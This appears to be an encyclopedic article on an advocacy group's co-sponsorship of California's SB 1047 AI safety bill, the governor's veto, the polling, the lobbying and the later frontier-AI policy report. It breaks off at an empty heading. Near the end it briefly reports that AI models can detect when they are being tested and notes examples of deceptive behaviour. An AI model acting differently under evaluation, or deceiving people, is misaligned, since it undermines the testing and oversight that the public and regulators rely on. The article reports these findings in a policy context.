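# Economic Security California Action and the Veto of California's AI Safety Bill SB 1047

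## The bill, its co-sponsor and the governor's reasons for the veto

California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) would have required developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence (AI) models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024, and both houses of the legislature passed it in late August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September and asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should regulate such models. Economic Security California Action (ESCAA), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, condemned the veto and doubted that the study would produce anything meaningful. A year later, ESCAA cited the study's report in support of a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed.

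### Why a group concerned with economic power backed an AI safety bill

In California, a co-sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and helps its author shape and promote it. SB 1047 had three. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, and Encode Justice is a youth movement for AI regulation. The third, ESCAA, came from economic advocacy. It is the California affiliate of the Economic Security Project, a national organisation that by its own account began in 2016 as a call for direct cash payments to Americans. The Economic Security Project launched ESCAA on 30 January 2024 to work on guaranteed income, tax credits and opposition to corporate monopolies, with AI as a new part of the anti-monopoly work (Economic Security Project, 2024).

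Nine days later the group announced the bill. Its release, Economic Security California's *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), is mostly about CalCompute, the part of SB 1047 that proposed a public cluster of computers on which researchers, startups and community groups could develop AI. Training an advanced model takes data centres full of specialised chips. Natalie Foster, the Economic Security Project's president and co-founder, argued in the CalMatters commentary *If California actually wants to lead on AI* (2025) that Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate the supply of these, which shuts out anyone who cannot afford them. Foster proposed a public option, modelled on the postal service, that would run alongside the private providers. New York had already set up a similar project, a $400 million university consortium called Empire AI.

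It is less well documented how CalCompute and safety testing ended up in the same bill. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, heard from anonymous supporters of the bill that the economic group came up with CalCompute and somebody then made a deal to combine its wishes with those of the safety advocates. His account is second-hand, but it fits the February release and the notes to the Computer Says Maybe podcast episode *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?*, which credit Teri Olle, the group's director, with contributing to the CalCompute provisions. Olle defended both parts of the bill. In Economic Security California's *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), she objected to "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" deciding what is safe and beneficial for everyone else. Safety rules and public computing would each reduce those CEOs' control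 over that decision.

### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", those whose training both used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. A company that fine-tuned (further trained) an existing covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the main computing threshold, so the rules would have applied first to the next generation.

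The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. It included other harms of comparable gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

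Under the bill, before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm, what safeguards it would use and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and give the attorney general the full one on request. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and the bill forbade release if an unreasonable risk remained. Starting in 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), within 72 hours.

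The bill based liability on a standard of reasonable care. The attorney general could sue for damages and injunctions. If a violation caused death, injury or loss of property, or imminently threatened public safety, the state could also seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the threshold, those limits are about $10 million and $30 million. Earlier drafts were stricter. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Kohler's (2024) analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, the amendments removed a tougher standard of "reasonable assurance", criminal penalties for perjury, and some of the state's power to act before any harm occurred.

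The whistleblower provisions were broader than the rest of the bill. They would have barred developers of covered models from silencing or punishing employees or contractors who warned the attorney general or the labor commissioner of an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model in question fell below the threshold for coverage and nobody had broken a law.

Each year from 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would issue regulations and guidance, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would appoint five of the board's members. The regulations could raise or lower the computing threshold, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold.

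Amendments scaled back the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The successive versions collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the bill at first required the Department of Technology to commission consultants to create the cluster. After the August amendments, the version that reached the governor instead set up a 14-member consortium to design a framework for the cluster and report by January 2026, and this work depended on money in a future budget.

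### The opponents' case

Google, Meta, OpenAI and the main technology trade associations opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Their central claim was that it would slow innovation and push it out of the state. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. It also argued that federal agencies with the relevant expertise should handle weapons risks, because a patchwork of state laws would spread scarce talent thin. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the threat of departure a "tired argument", since the bill applied to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it had its headquarters. His reply answers the point about headquarters but responds less well to the worry that companies would not release some models in California, which Representative Zoe Lofgren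 had raised and OpenAI quoted.

The California Chamber of Commerce made the fullest case in its *Floor Alert* (2024), written for a coalition of business groups, which compared the bill to holding an engine's designer responsible for every vehicle that anyone might later build around it. A third party could fine-tune a released model on weapons data that the original developer had never used. The comparison overstates the liability, because the final text required reasonable care and excluded harms that the developer's own work had not caused or materially enabled. But developers did have to test for what later modifications might do to their models, and this was a real difficulty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill, had doubted in June whether a developer could guarantee safety against fine-tuning on the scale the bill allowed for. A few hundred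 thousand tokens (fragments of text) can begin to change a model's behaviour, while its first training uses trillions.

This mattered most for open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom Newsom later chose as one of the study's three leaders, argued that the shutdown requirement would deter people from building on such models and would hurt academic researchers most. The final version applied the requirement only to models and copies under the developer's own control, which removes much of that objection. Kohler records measured support for the bill from Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated and which had obtained some of the amendments, and warmer support from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

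### The veto message

Newsom had hinted that he was undecided. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes an interview in which he told the Los Angeles Times that it was one of those bills "where it depends on who the last person on the call was". His veto message (Newsom, 2024), about three pages long, opens with the fact that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, then makes a series of connected objections.

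Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and computation that go into a model or on the system's actual risks, whatever its size. But the bill's duties began before training, when there is no system to evaluate. The Chamber had itself made this point against an earlier draft, which let developers escape the rules by certifying in advance that a model would be harmless. Cost and computation are crude measures, but a developer knows them before training. The Assembly committee had accepted that a smaller model could turn out dangerous or a larger one harmless, which was why it let regulators adjust the computing threshold.

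Newsom then argued that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". On its own, the point about small models supports a wider bill, or at least letting regulators lower the cost threshold as well as the computing one. A dangerous model that cost $50 million to train would have escaped the safety duties, and the agency could not have extended them to cover it. Yet Newsom proposed no extension, and in the same sentence he worried about curtailing innovation, which a wider bill would presumably curtail more.

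The argument supports a veto only if partial protection is worse than none. That could be true if the law led people to drop their guard, but Newsom offered no evidence that it would. In the same message, he took credit for signing more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks", each of which is also partial. Astral Codex Ten concluded that nobody actually wanted the bill rejected for being too lenient on small models. That is nearly right. The Chamber had complained a month earlier that the bill was "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", leaving cheaper models unchecked, but it also held that no amendment could repair the bill, so its argument led to no bill rather than a broader one.

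Newsom's objection about deployment is easier to defend. SB 1047 applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Newsom wrote that it therefore applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system. A developer would indeed have needed the protocol and the audits even for a large model that people used only for trivial tasks. Colorado had instead regulated high-risk uses, in a law that aims to prevent discrimination. That approach may not suit catastrophic harm, because a general-purpose model has no single place of deployment, and the same model that drafts letters might help somebody design a pathogen. Alexander argued that if terrorists fine-tune a model, a rule on end uses leaves the state regulating the terrorists.

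Newsom's last objection was that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he wanted rules that keep pace with the technology. His message does not define the phrase or specify what finding would be enough. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), his accompanying statement used almost the same words to describe the work that Li and the other experts were to do, so he was then commissioning the analysis he found missing. The bill did have ways to keep pace, including yearly reviews of each protocol and regular updates to the computing threshold. Admittedly, the state had not itself studied where the technology was heading. But waiting for better evidence is also risky. The Assembly committee's 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, quotes an international scientific report's warning that a sudden leap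 in capabilities could leave society unprepared.

Newsom conceded a great deal in explaining the veto. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, which rejects the main argument in OpenAI's letter. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, found the line about protocols hard to reconcile with the veto, since the main effect of SB 1047 would have been to make developers write, publish and follow them. The two are compatible if Newsom objected only to the bill's criteria for whom to cover. In that case an amendment might have been enough. Wiener complained that the governor's office had not offered its criticisms while there was still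 time to change the bill.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a release from his office, Senator Scott Wiener replied that the veto message faulted SB 1047 because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". This does not quite show that the message contradicts itself, since a badly drawn threshold can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. The objection is stronger as a complaint about the remedy, because the veto left developers with no binding rules on catastrophic risk. Wiener also called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis, given the researchers who had helped to write it. CalChamber thanked the governor and repeated that the bill "would have stifled AI innovation".

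Newsom's veto message does not mention CalCompute, the proposal for the state to plan a public computing cluster. It summarises the safety duties and the Board, and all its objections concern the regulation of models. CalCompute failed because it was in the same bill. In CalMatters the following January, Foster described the proposal as "hidden in the bill" and urged legislators not to let it die with the veto.

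## What the organisation said about the veto

Teri Olle responded for ESCAA on the day of the veto. She opened both versions of her statement by writing that Newsom's decision "forfeits our country's most promising opportunity to implement responsible guardrails" around AI, and that the bill's failure demonstrated "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". In the fuller version, Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), Olle added that 80 percent of voters nationally supported the bill. She wrote that the veto left the public hoping for voluntary commitments from companies while Congress stalled, and that California had missed a chance to drive innovation "by democratizing access to the technology".

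The shorter version appeared in the three co-sponsors' joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), and Senator Scott Wiener's office used the same text. In it, Olle dropped the 80 percent figure, the voluntary commitments and the point about access. She wrote instead that most voters do not trust companies to put safety first, and that the veto exposed "a dangerous disconnect between public interest and policy action". The joint release refers readers to the fuller statement, so the cuts may have been for length, but they removed the coalition's only reference to public access. The joint release also does not mention CalCompute, though Wiener's office mentioned it at the top of its own release.

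The other co-sponsors wrote mainly about catastrophe, while Olle named no particular disaster in either version. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" because catastrophic threats might arrive quickly. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice warned of AI systems that could shut down the power grid or create biological weapons.

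Other supporters of the bill shared ESCAA's hostility to large companies. Wiener called the veto a setback for "oversight of massive corporations", and the head of Accountable Tech, a campaign group that supported the bill, called it "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". Olle's case depended much less on forecasts than those of her fellow co-sponsors. Somebody who thinks an AI catastrophe unlikely has little reason to accept Calvin's argument, but might still object to a few companies making decisions for everyone else. However, Olle's argument supported SB 1047 less directly, because the bill's safety duties did little about market power.

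Opinions differed on whether the bill was the country's best chance of guardrails. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, thought it would have pushed Congress to act, according to White and Korte (2024) in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the industry, told KQED for *California Blinks* that amendments had watered the bill down and that its value was mainly symbolic. The word "forfeits" was also too strong, since Newsom signed a narrower bill a year later.

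### The 80 percent figure

The figure comes from a YouGov poll commissioned by Economic Security Project Action, which, like Olle, supported the bill. The group announced the result on 18 September in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), a release that identifies it as a co-sponsor of the bill. Olle's veto statement does not mention who commissioned the poll.

According to the full results in Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), YouGov told respondents that the bill would require companies to test "the next generation of most powerful AI systems" before release and add reasonable safeguards to any that could be used to cause catastrophic harm. It also told them that the attorney general could hold companies accountable if they failed to add those safeguards. Given that description, 78 percent supported the bill, 12 percent opposed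 it and 10 percent were unsure. YouGov then asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no unsure option, and 80 percent chose signing, including 90 percent of Democrats and 71 percent of Republicans.

This is a reasonable summary of the main duties, but respondents were not told about costs or the opponents' objections. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) had used almost identical wording in May and found 77 percent support. The joint release repeated that number as the share of California voters who supported the bill, although the survey predated the August amendments.

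The wording of the California Chamber of Commerce's own poll was far more slanted. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, first told voters that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. He then said that under SB 1047 small startups might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and that the law might drive companies out of the state. Only 28 percent supported it. The safety duties would have applied to a startup only if its spending on a model passed the bill's cost thresholds. The journalist Garrison Lovely, who was sympathetic to the bill, obtained the full questions for The American Prospect. A Chamber representative told him that the wording came directly from the bill's language on penalties. Olle called the poll "questionable at best and devious at worst", and noted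 that even these questions had not produced a majority against the bill.

The most useful poll is the one that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, wrote with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of the bill. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62 percent of respondents supported the bill. They had read about the audits and the new state board, as well as opponents' warning that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in the industry.

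| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Sample | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research | 18–22 May | 800 likely California voters | 77% | – |
| Rosenblatt, for the Chamber | 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, by YouGov | 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | 78% | 12% |
| AIPI, with Ball | 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | 62% | 25% |

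Lovely conceded in The Guardian that groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or conducted the favourable surveys, and cited the poll with Ball in answer to charges of bias. The poll is a good answer on the general question, since most people seem to want developers to test powerful models even after they hear the other side. But support was lower than 80 percent when AIPI set out fuller arguments and named prominent people on each side, with 48 percent siding with the supporters and 33 percent with the critics.

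None of the questions covered whether training cost and computation are sensible criteria for choosing which models to regulate, and few respondents could have given an informed answer. Newsom objected mainly to those criteria, so a voter could want the tests and still agree with his veto. The "disconnect" in Olle's shorter statement is therefore easier to show for regulation in general than for this bill.

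The polls also don't establish how much voters cared. AIPI describes AI as a less salient political issue than others, which would make it less politically risky for a governor to go against public opinion. When its poll asked which worried people more, 54 percent chose bad actors using AI and 31 percent chose the concentration of power in Big Tech and closed models. The second is ESCAA's characteristic concern, although the question presented it as a reason to protect open AI and so to oppose the bill.

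### Did the industry's influence decide it?

The industry lobbied hard against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, hired the lobbyist Jason Kinney, whose birthday party Newsom had attended in breach of the state's COVID rules. The startup incubator Y Combinator hired its first California lobbyist, who also had close ties to Newsom. Bloomberg's *Startups Get Their Own DC Advocate With Y Combinator's Luther Lowe* (2024) credits Lowe, the incubator's head of public policy, with organising a pressure campaign. White and Korte list the investor Ron Conway among the opponents. He had donated $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten.

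Some of the campaign against the bill was misleading. *Lies and deception*, by Lovely and Shakeel Hashim, quotes Andreessen Horowitz's claim that developers would have to prove their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. The bill at that point required "reasonable assurance" and expressly did not require certainty.

The campaign's cost is harder to establish. In the poll release, Olle had described a "multi-million dollar campaign", and Google reported spending a record $10.7 million on lobbying between July and September. But CalMatters (2024) found that most of it went to two associations that advertised against bills to make technology platforms pay for journalism. Wiener said Google's effort against SB 1047 "was not a tidal wave of activity" and took place largely online. California requires each employer of lobbyists to report only a quarterly total, as another CalMatters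 analysis (2024) explains, so it is impossible to tell from the disclosures what anyone spent on this bill.

The votes also complicate Olle's claim. SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 49 to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. The industry won amendments in the legislature but could not stop the bill there, so it needed Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Supporters were pressing Newsom too. They included unions and Hollywood actors, and the co-sponsors counted more than 4,000 calls to his office in September.

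Newsom may not have needed much persuading. At a Salesforce conference that month, he said "I want to maintain our dominance" in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the company's chief executive. The Los Angeles Times article *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) identifies Benioff as godfather to Newsom's oldest child. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor, told Politico that the technology industry drives the largest swings in the state's income tax revenue. A governor who depends on that money has reason to protect the industry even if nobody lobbies him. Olle's phrase about "enduring power" fits this dependence better than a single campaign.

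Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested to KQED that officials who could not judge the technical claims may have thought a veto was safer. Even if so, industry still mattered, because its warnings caused much of their doubt.

Newsom's spokesperson, Bob Salladay, told Politico that the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry" and that the state could protect the public and foster innovation together. He pointed to the AI bills Newsom had signed that month, 17 in all, including a ban on political deepfakes and a measure giving performers more control over their digital likenesses. Another requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and one described in CSET's *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation, SB 1047* requires watermarking. These laws are decent evidence against the idea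 that Newsom would give the industry whatever it wanted. They are weaker evidence about SB 1047, because none of these examples would make a company test a model for catastrophic harm before releasing it. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, was not persuaded by the number of bills and wrote that the governor had "listened to the Metas, Googles, and OpenAIs of the world".

Lobbying probably helped bring about the veto, but the reporting does not show that Newsom would otherwise have signed the bill. In *State Yields on AI Laws*, Wong (2025) reported that activists believed companies' threats to leave California had led politicians to weaken or drop further AI rules.

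### Voluntary commitments and the lesson of social media

Olle's account of what remained after the veto was better supported. In 2023 leading AI companies had agreed with the White House to test their models and share information about them, and supporters said SB 1047 would have made similar steps compulsory, according to ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*. In Congress, the House science committee had recently advanced nine AI bills, but KQED found that no bill as broad as SB 1047 had left any committee. Olle's phrase "at the mercy of Big Tech" was close to accurate for catastrophic risk, but too strong for AI in general, because Newsom had signed other AI laws and federal regulators had said they were ready to use existing ones.

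Olle gave a historical reason for not trusting the voluntary commitments. In Lovely's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024), an article for the magazine Jacobin, she said that social media had been the last moment of this kind, that "we blinked", and that "we are now still trying to pick up the pieces". An unnamed senior safety researcher at a leading AI company told Lovely that voluntary rules work until companies get close to human-level AI, and that competitive pressure then takes over.

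The comparison with social media explains why ESCAA preferred to act early, before companies and users settled into habits that are hard to change. It is a weaker argument for SB 1047's particular rules. Hardly anyone in the first years of social media could have said which law would prevent the later harm, and Newsom complained of a similar lack of knowledge about AI. Still, delay could be worse with AI than it was with social media, because some of the harms the bill covered, such as mass deaths from an engineered pathogen, cannot be undone.

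### The case for keeping CalCompute

Olle was referring to CalCompute when she wrote of "democratizing access". After the August amendments, the version of CalCompute that California lost in the veto was only a plan for a computing cluster.

In a poll from the bill's supporters, YouGov followed the safety questions by telling respondents that the bill would also create a publicly owned cloud computing centre, and asked again whether Newsom should sign. The share in favour fell from 80 to 72 percent, and among Republicans from 71 to 59 percent. The centre was the part of the bill closest to ESCAA's own aims, but mentioning it seems to have reduced support. Economic Security Project Action left this question out of its two-question summary of the poll, though the full results on its website include it.

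Natalie Foster argued for CalCompute at greater length in the January 2025 CalMatters commentary on the dominance of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Foster compared computing power to a highway system that AI developers depend on, and warned that the biggest technology companies were already spending billions to entrench their lead. Foster argued that a public network could put society's needs ahead of commercial ones because it would not have to make a profit. Besides the postal service and New York's Empire AI, Foster cited public investment in broadband, a British programme that gives researchers access to advanced computing, and the United Arab Emirates' spending on cloud infrastructure. Foster hoped California's version would become a template for federal action.

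These precedents show that governments can pay for such infrastructure, but not that it would loosen the three companies' hold. Foster gave no estimate of what CalCompute would cost. Empire AI's entire budget would pay to train fewer than four of the models that SB 1047 covered. A cluster on New York's scale could be valuable to a university laboratory or a small company, but it would hardly let them compete with Google on the largest models. Because Foster's argument barely touched on safety testing, a legislator could accept it without reopening the fight over SB 1047.

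## The working group, the dispute over its leaders and its report

After the veto of SB 1047, the prospects for safety rules in California depended heavily on a study that Newsom announced the same day. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) reports that he asked three academics to help the state develop "workable guardrails" for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They were to focus on an "empirical, science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and their risks. Newsom promised to keep working with the legislature in its next session. White and Korte noted in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* that he did not specify what the guardrails would look like or when they would take effect.

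Fei-Fei Li co-directs the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and created ImageNet, a pioneering AI project. Jennifer Tour Chayes is dean of the College of Computing, Data Science, and Society at the University of California, Berkeley. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Stanford and Berkeley were already working with the state under Newsom's 2023 executive order on AI. The Los Angeles Times suggested that Newsom made the announcement "perhaps anticipating criticism of the veto". The bill's co-sponsors still criticized the veto.

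### The dispute over Fei-Fei Li

Less than eight weeks before the veto, Li (2024) argued in Fortune, in *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm*, that SB 1047 would damage the parts of the AI world already behind the technology giants. She wrote that the bill would hold developers liable for misuse even though they could not foresee every use of a model. She also objected to the shutdown requirement, the "arbitrary threshold" of $100 million and the bill's silence on bias and deepfakes. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill did not require anyone to predict every use, that it required reasonable safeguards against a short list of severe harms, and that leading companies had already volunteered to do much of this.

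Li wrote that she was not against governing AI, and offered to work with Senator Scott Wiener on a different law. She also called for more public investment, because university researchers had far less data and computing power than Big Tech. CalCompute was meant to address that shortage, but Li did not mention it.

Li also had her own startup, World Labs, which had raised $230 million, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Fortune's author note on her August article does not mention the company.

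Teri Olle told Politico it was "ironic" to put people in charge of safety guardrails "who have been very outspoken against it", and said this made her "skeptical that that's going to result in anything meaningful". Olle spoke of "people", but the article identifies only Li as an opponent of the bill.

Li replied in a statement to White and Korte that it would be ironic to write safeguards "without involving the experts who are building in AI", including leaders from universities and startups. She said that if those leaders had a conflict of interest, so did Big Tech's executives, who still had "the biggest seat at the table".

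This mostly answers a complaint about the startup, which other supporters of the bill had raised. Olle, at least in the words Politico quoted, objected to Li's record on SB 1047. Expertise doesn't settle that objection, since Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were experts too and had backed the bill. The comparison with Big Tech was also unlikely to persuade ESCAA, which had spent the year complaining about Big Tech's influence. Newsom had also asked Li to help lead the study, which was more than a seat at the table.

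The suspicion about World Labs looks weaker. To come under SB 1047 by training its own model, the company would have had to spend more than two-fifths of the money it had raised on that model alone. It is easier to imagine the company being covered for spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning somebody else's covered model, but Li's published arguments were mainly about open models and universities. There was also a case for appointing a critic, since a group of the bill's supporters might have written a stronger report that Newsom then ignored.

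### How the group worked

The three leaders set out their plans on 11 December in the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2024). They would review the latest research, share a draft in the first quarter of 2025, collect comments and publish a final report by the summer. They kept to this timetable. The draft came out on 18 March, and the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025) invited experts and other interested parties to comment by 8 April.

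The final version followed on 17 June, while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's spending bill. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025) presented the report as proof that California would go on leading while Washington dismantled protections. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 nine months earlier, but he was now defending the right of states to pass AI safety laws.

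The report's lead writers were Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. About twenty other scholars from Li, Chayes and Cuéllar's institutions advised, drafted or edited. The acknowledgements list 24 reviewers of the draft, most of them from universities and research institutes. One was Bengio, who had called SB 1047 "a positive and reasonable step" in Fortune nine days after Li's article (Bengio, 2024). None of the reviewers came from ESCAA.

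### What the report recommends

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) does not argue for or against any particular bill. It offers eight principles based on "trust but verify". Developers know more than anyone else about their own models, so the state should draw on their expertise but also make sure that outsiders can check their claims.

The report counts prediction, modelling and historical comparison as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. It notes that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do extensive damage. Much of the report's evidence comes from history. Tobacco companies emphasised doubt in public about the harms of smoking while their own research confirmed them, and energy companies later did the same about global warming, which they had accurately forecast. The internet's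 early designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student's program spread to between 5 and 10 percent of all connected machines within a day, but the weaknesses it exposed lasted into the commercial internet. Olle had drawn much the same lesson from social media, that early inaction is hard to undo.

Some commenters on the draft thought the comparisons to tobacco and energy companies were unfair, because AI companies publish safety reports and invite outsiders to attack their models. The report says the comparisons are not meant to suggest the same motives. Its argument depends only on companies knowing things the public doesn't and having a commercial reason to keep quiet, which is true of most industries.

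The report contains less analysis of AI's trajectory than Newsom had seemed to request. Bommasani and colleagues rely on an international scientific report led by Bengio for the state of the technology, and they repeat its finding that experts disagree about whether capabilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. They make no forecast of their own and instead recommend four main ways for policy to produce better evidence as the technology develops.

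A 2024 index of 14 major developers gave them an average score of 31 percent for transparency about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for transparency about what happens once people use their models. The working group's report recommends that developers disclose more about how they acquire data, their safety and security practices, and their testing before release. It also recommends seeking information on how people use the models from the companies that distribute them. The report predicts that the cost will be low because companies already produce much of this information for themselves.

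A developer can disclose only what it knows, so the report also calls for independent researchers to test models. Many companies' terms of service prohibit such research, and researchers who find flaws risk a ban or a lawsuit. The report favours a "safe harbor", a legal protection for people who test models in the public interest. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in March 2024 asking for one.

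*Whistleblower protection.* Existing laws tend to protect employees who report lawbreaking, but a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without doing anything illegal. The report suggests that legislators consider protecting a wider range of good-faith disclosures. It also raises the question of whether to cover contractors, which would improve accountability but cost more. SB 1047 would have protected a wider range of disclosures and covered contractors.

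In an adverse event reporting system, developers or users tell the government about harmful or dangerous incidents, as already happens with aircraft and vaccines. The report proposes making this compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. The list of reportable harms would start narrow, so that trivial reports do not bury serious ones, and grow as agencies learn more. The working group acknowledges that such a system could be expensive. Handling compulsory reports of cyber incidents may cost the federal government billions of dollars over ten years, though the group thinks the benefits are probably much larger. People also under-report even when the law requires reporting, as with reactions to vaccines. SB 1047's 72-hour rule was a version of the same idea, but it applied only to developers.

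### How the report compares with the veto message

Newsom objected mainly to SB 1047's use of cost and computation to decide which models to regulate. Bommasani and colleagues compare four kinds of threshold, the measurable cut-offs that decide whom a rule covers.

| What the threshold measures | Example | The authors' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Generally undesirable, since small firms can build influential models |
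| The cost of the model | Computation used in training | Not sufficient alone, but possibly useful as a first filter |
| The model's abilities | Results of tests for dangerous skills | Promising, but it is unclear which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Promising, but developers may not have the information |

They agree with Newsom that computation is a poor measure of risk. It doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model, and any fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms become more efficient. Developers had also begun to improve their models by using more computing power when a model answers a question, which a threshold based on training does not capture. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a fairly small developer could produce an influential model, which gives some support to Newsom's warning about looking only at the largest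 models.

The authors accept, however, that computation has the practical advantage of being known before training. Test results, impact and Newsom's preferred criterion, where people deploy a model, are known too late for a rule about how to train it. The authors conclude that computation may work best as an "initial filter" that identifies, with little effort, the developers who deserve a closer look.

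SB 1047 did not work that way, because it required any developer who crossed both its thresholds to meet all the main safety duties. The report describes only the cost threshold. The bill would have fit the report's advice better with a second stage, in which the heaviest duties applied only to models that tests showed to have dangerous skills. That would have been a substantial amendment, but it would have kept the first stage, which Newsom disliked.

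The report also said that by June 2025 there was more evidence than at the time of the veto that AI could help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and more reason to worry about people losing control of it. The evidence had grown even in the three months since the draft. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that they were necessary, and Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. There was also new evidence that models can often detect when somebody is testing them, so tests might underestimate the danger.

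Much of this evidence came from the companies' own reports, and the working group's report did not treat the examples of deceptive behaviour as an immediate threat. Newsom could fairly reply that he had not seen any of these results in September 2024. But the bill's supporters had wanted rules in place before such results arrived, and the report warned that the opportunity to set up effective governance "may not remain open indefinitely". It added that if the people most worried about AI turned out to be right, doing nothing would have extremely serious consequences. The emphasis of the veto message was quite different, although Newsom had also written that California could not wait for a catastrophe.

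The report is much weaker than SB 1047 on enforcement. None of its eight principles would forbid the release of a dangerous model, require a way to shut one down or set penalties, even though Newsom had called for clear and enforceable consequences in his veto message. Whether the report was "meaningful" in Olle's sense depends on what she was hoping for. It was no substitute for the bill, but in it a group that included one of the bill's best-known critics endorsed, at the governor's request, the reasoning behind several of the bill's provisions.

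### Reactions and the consultation

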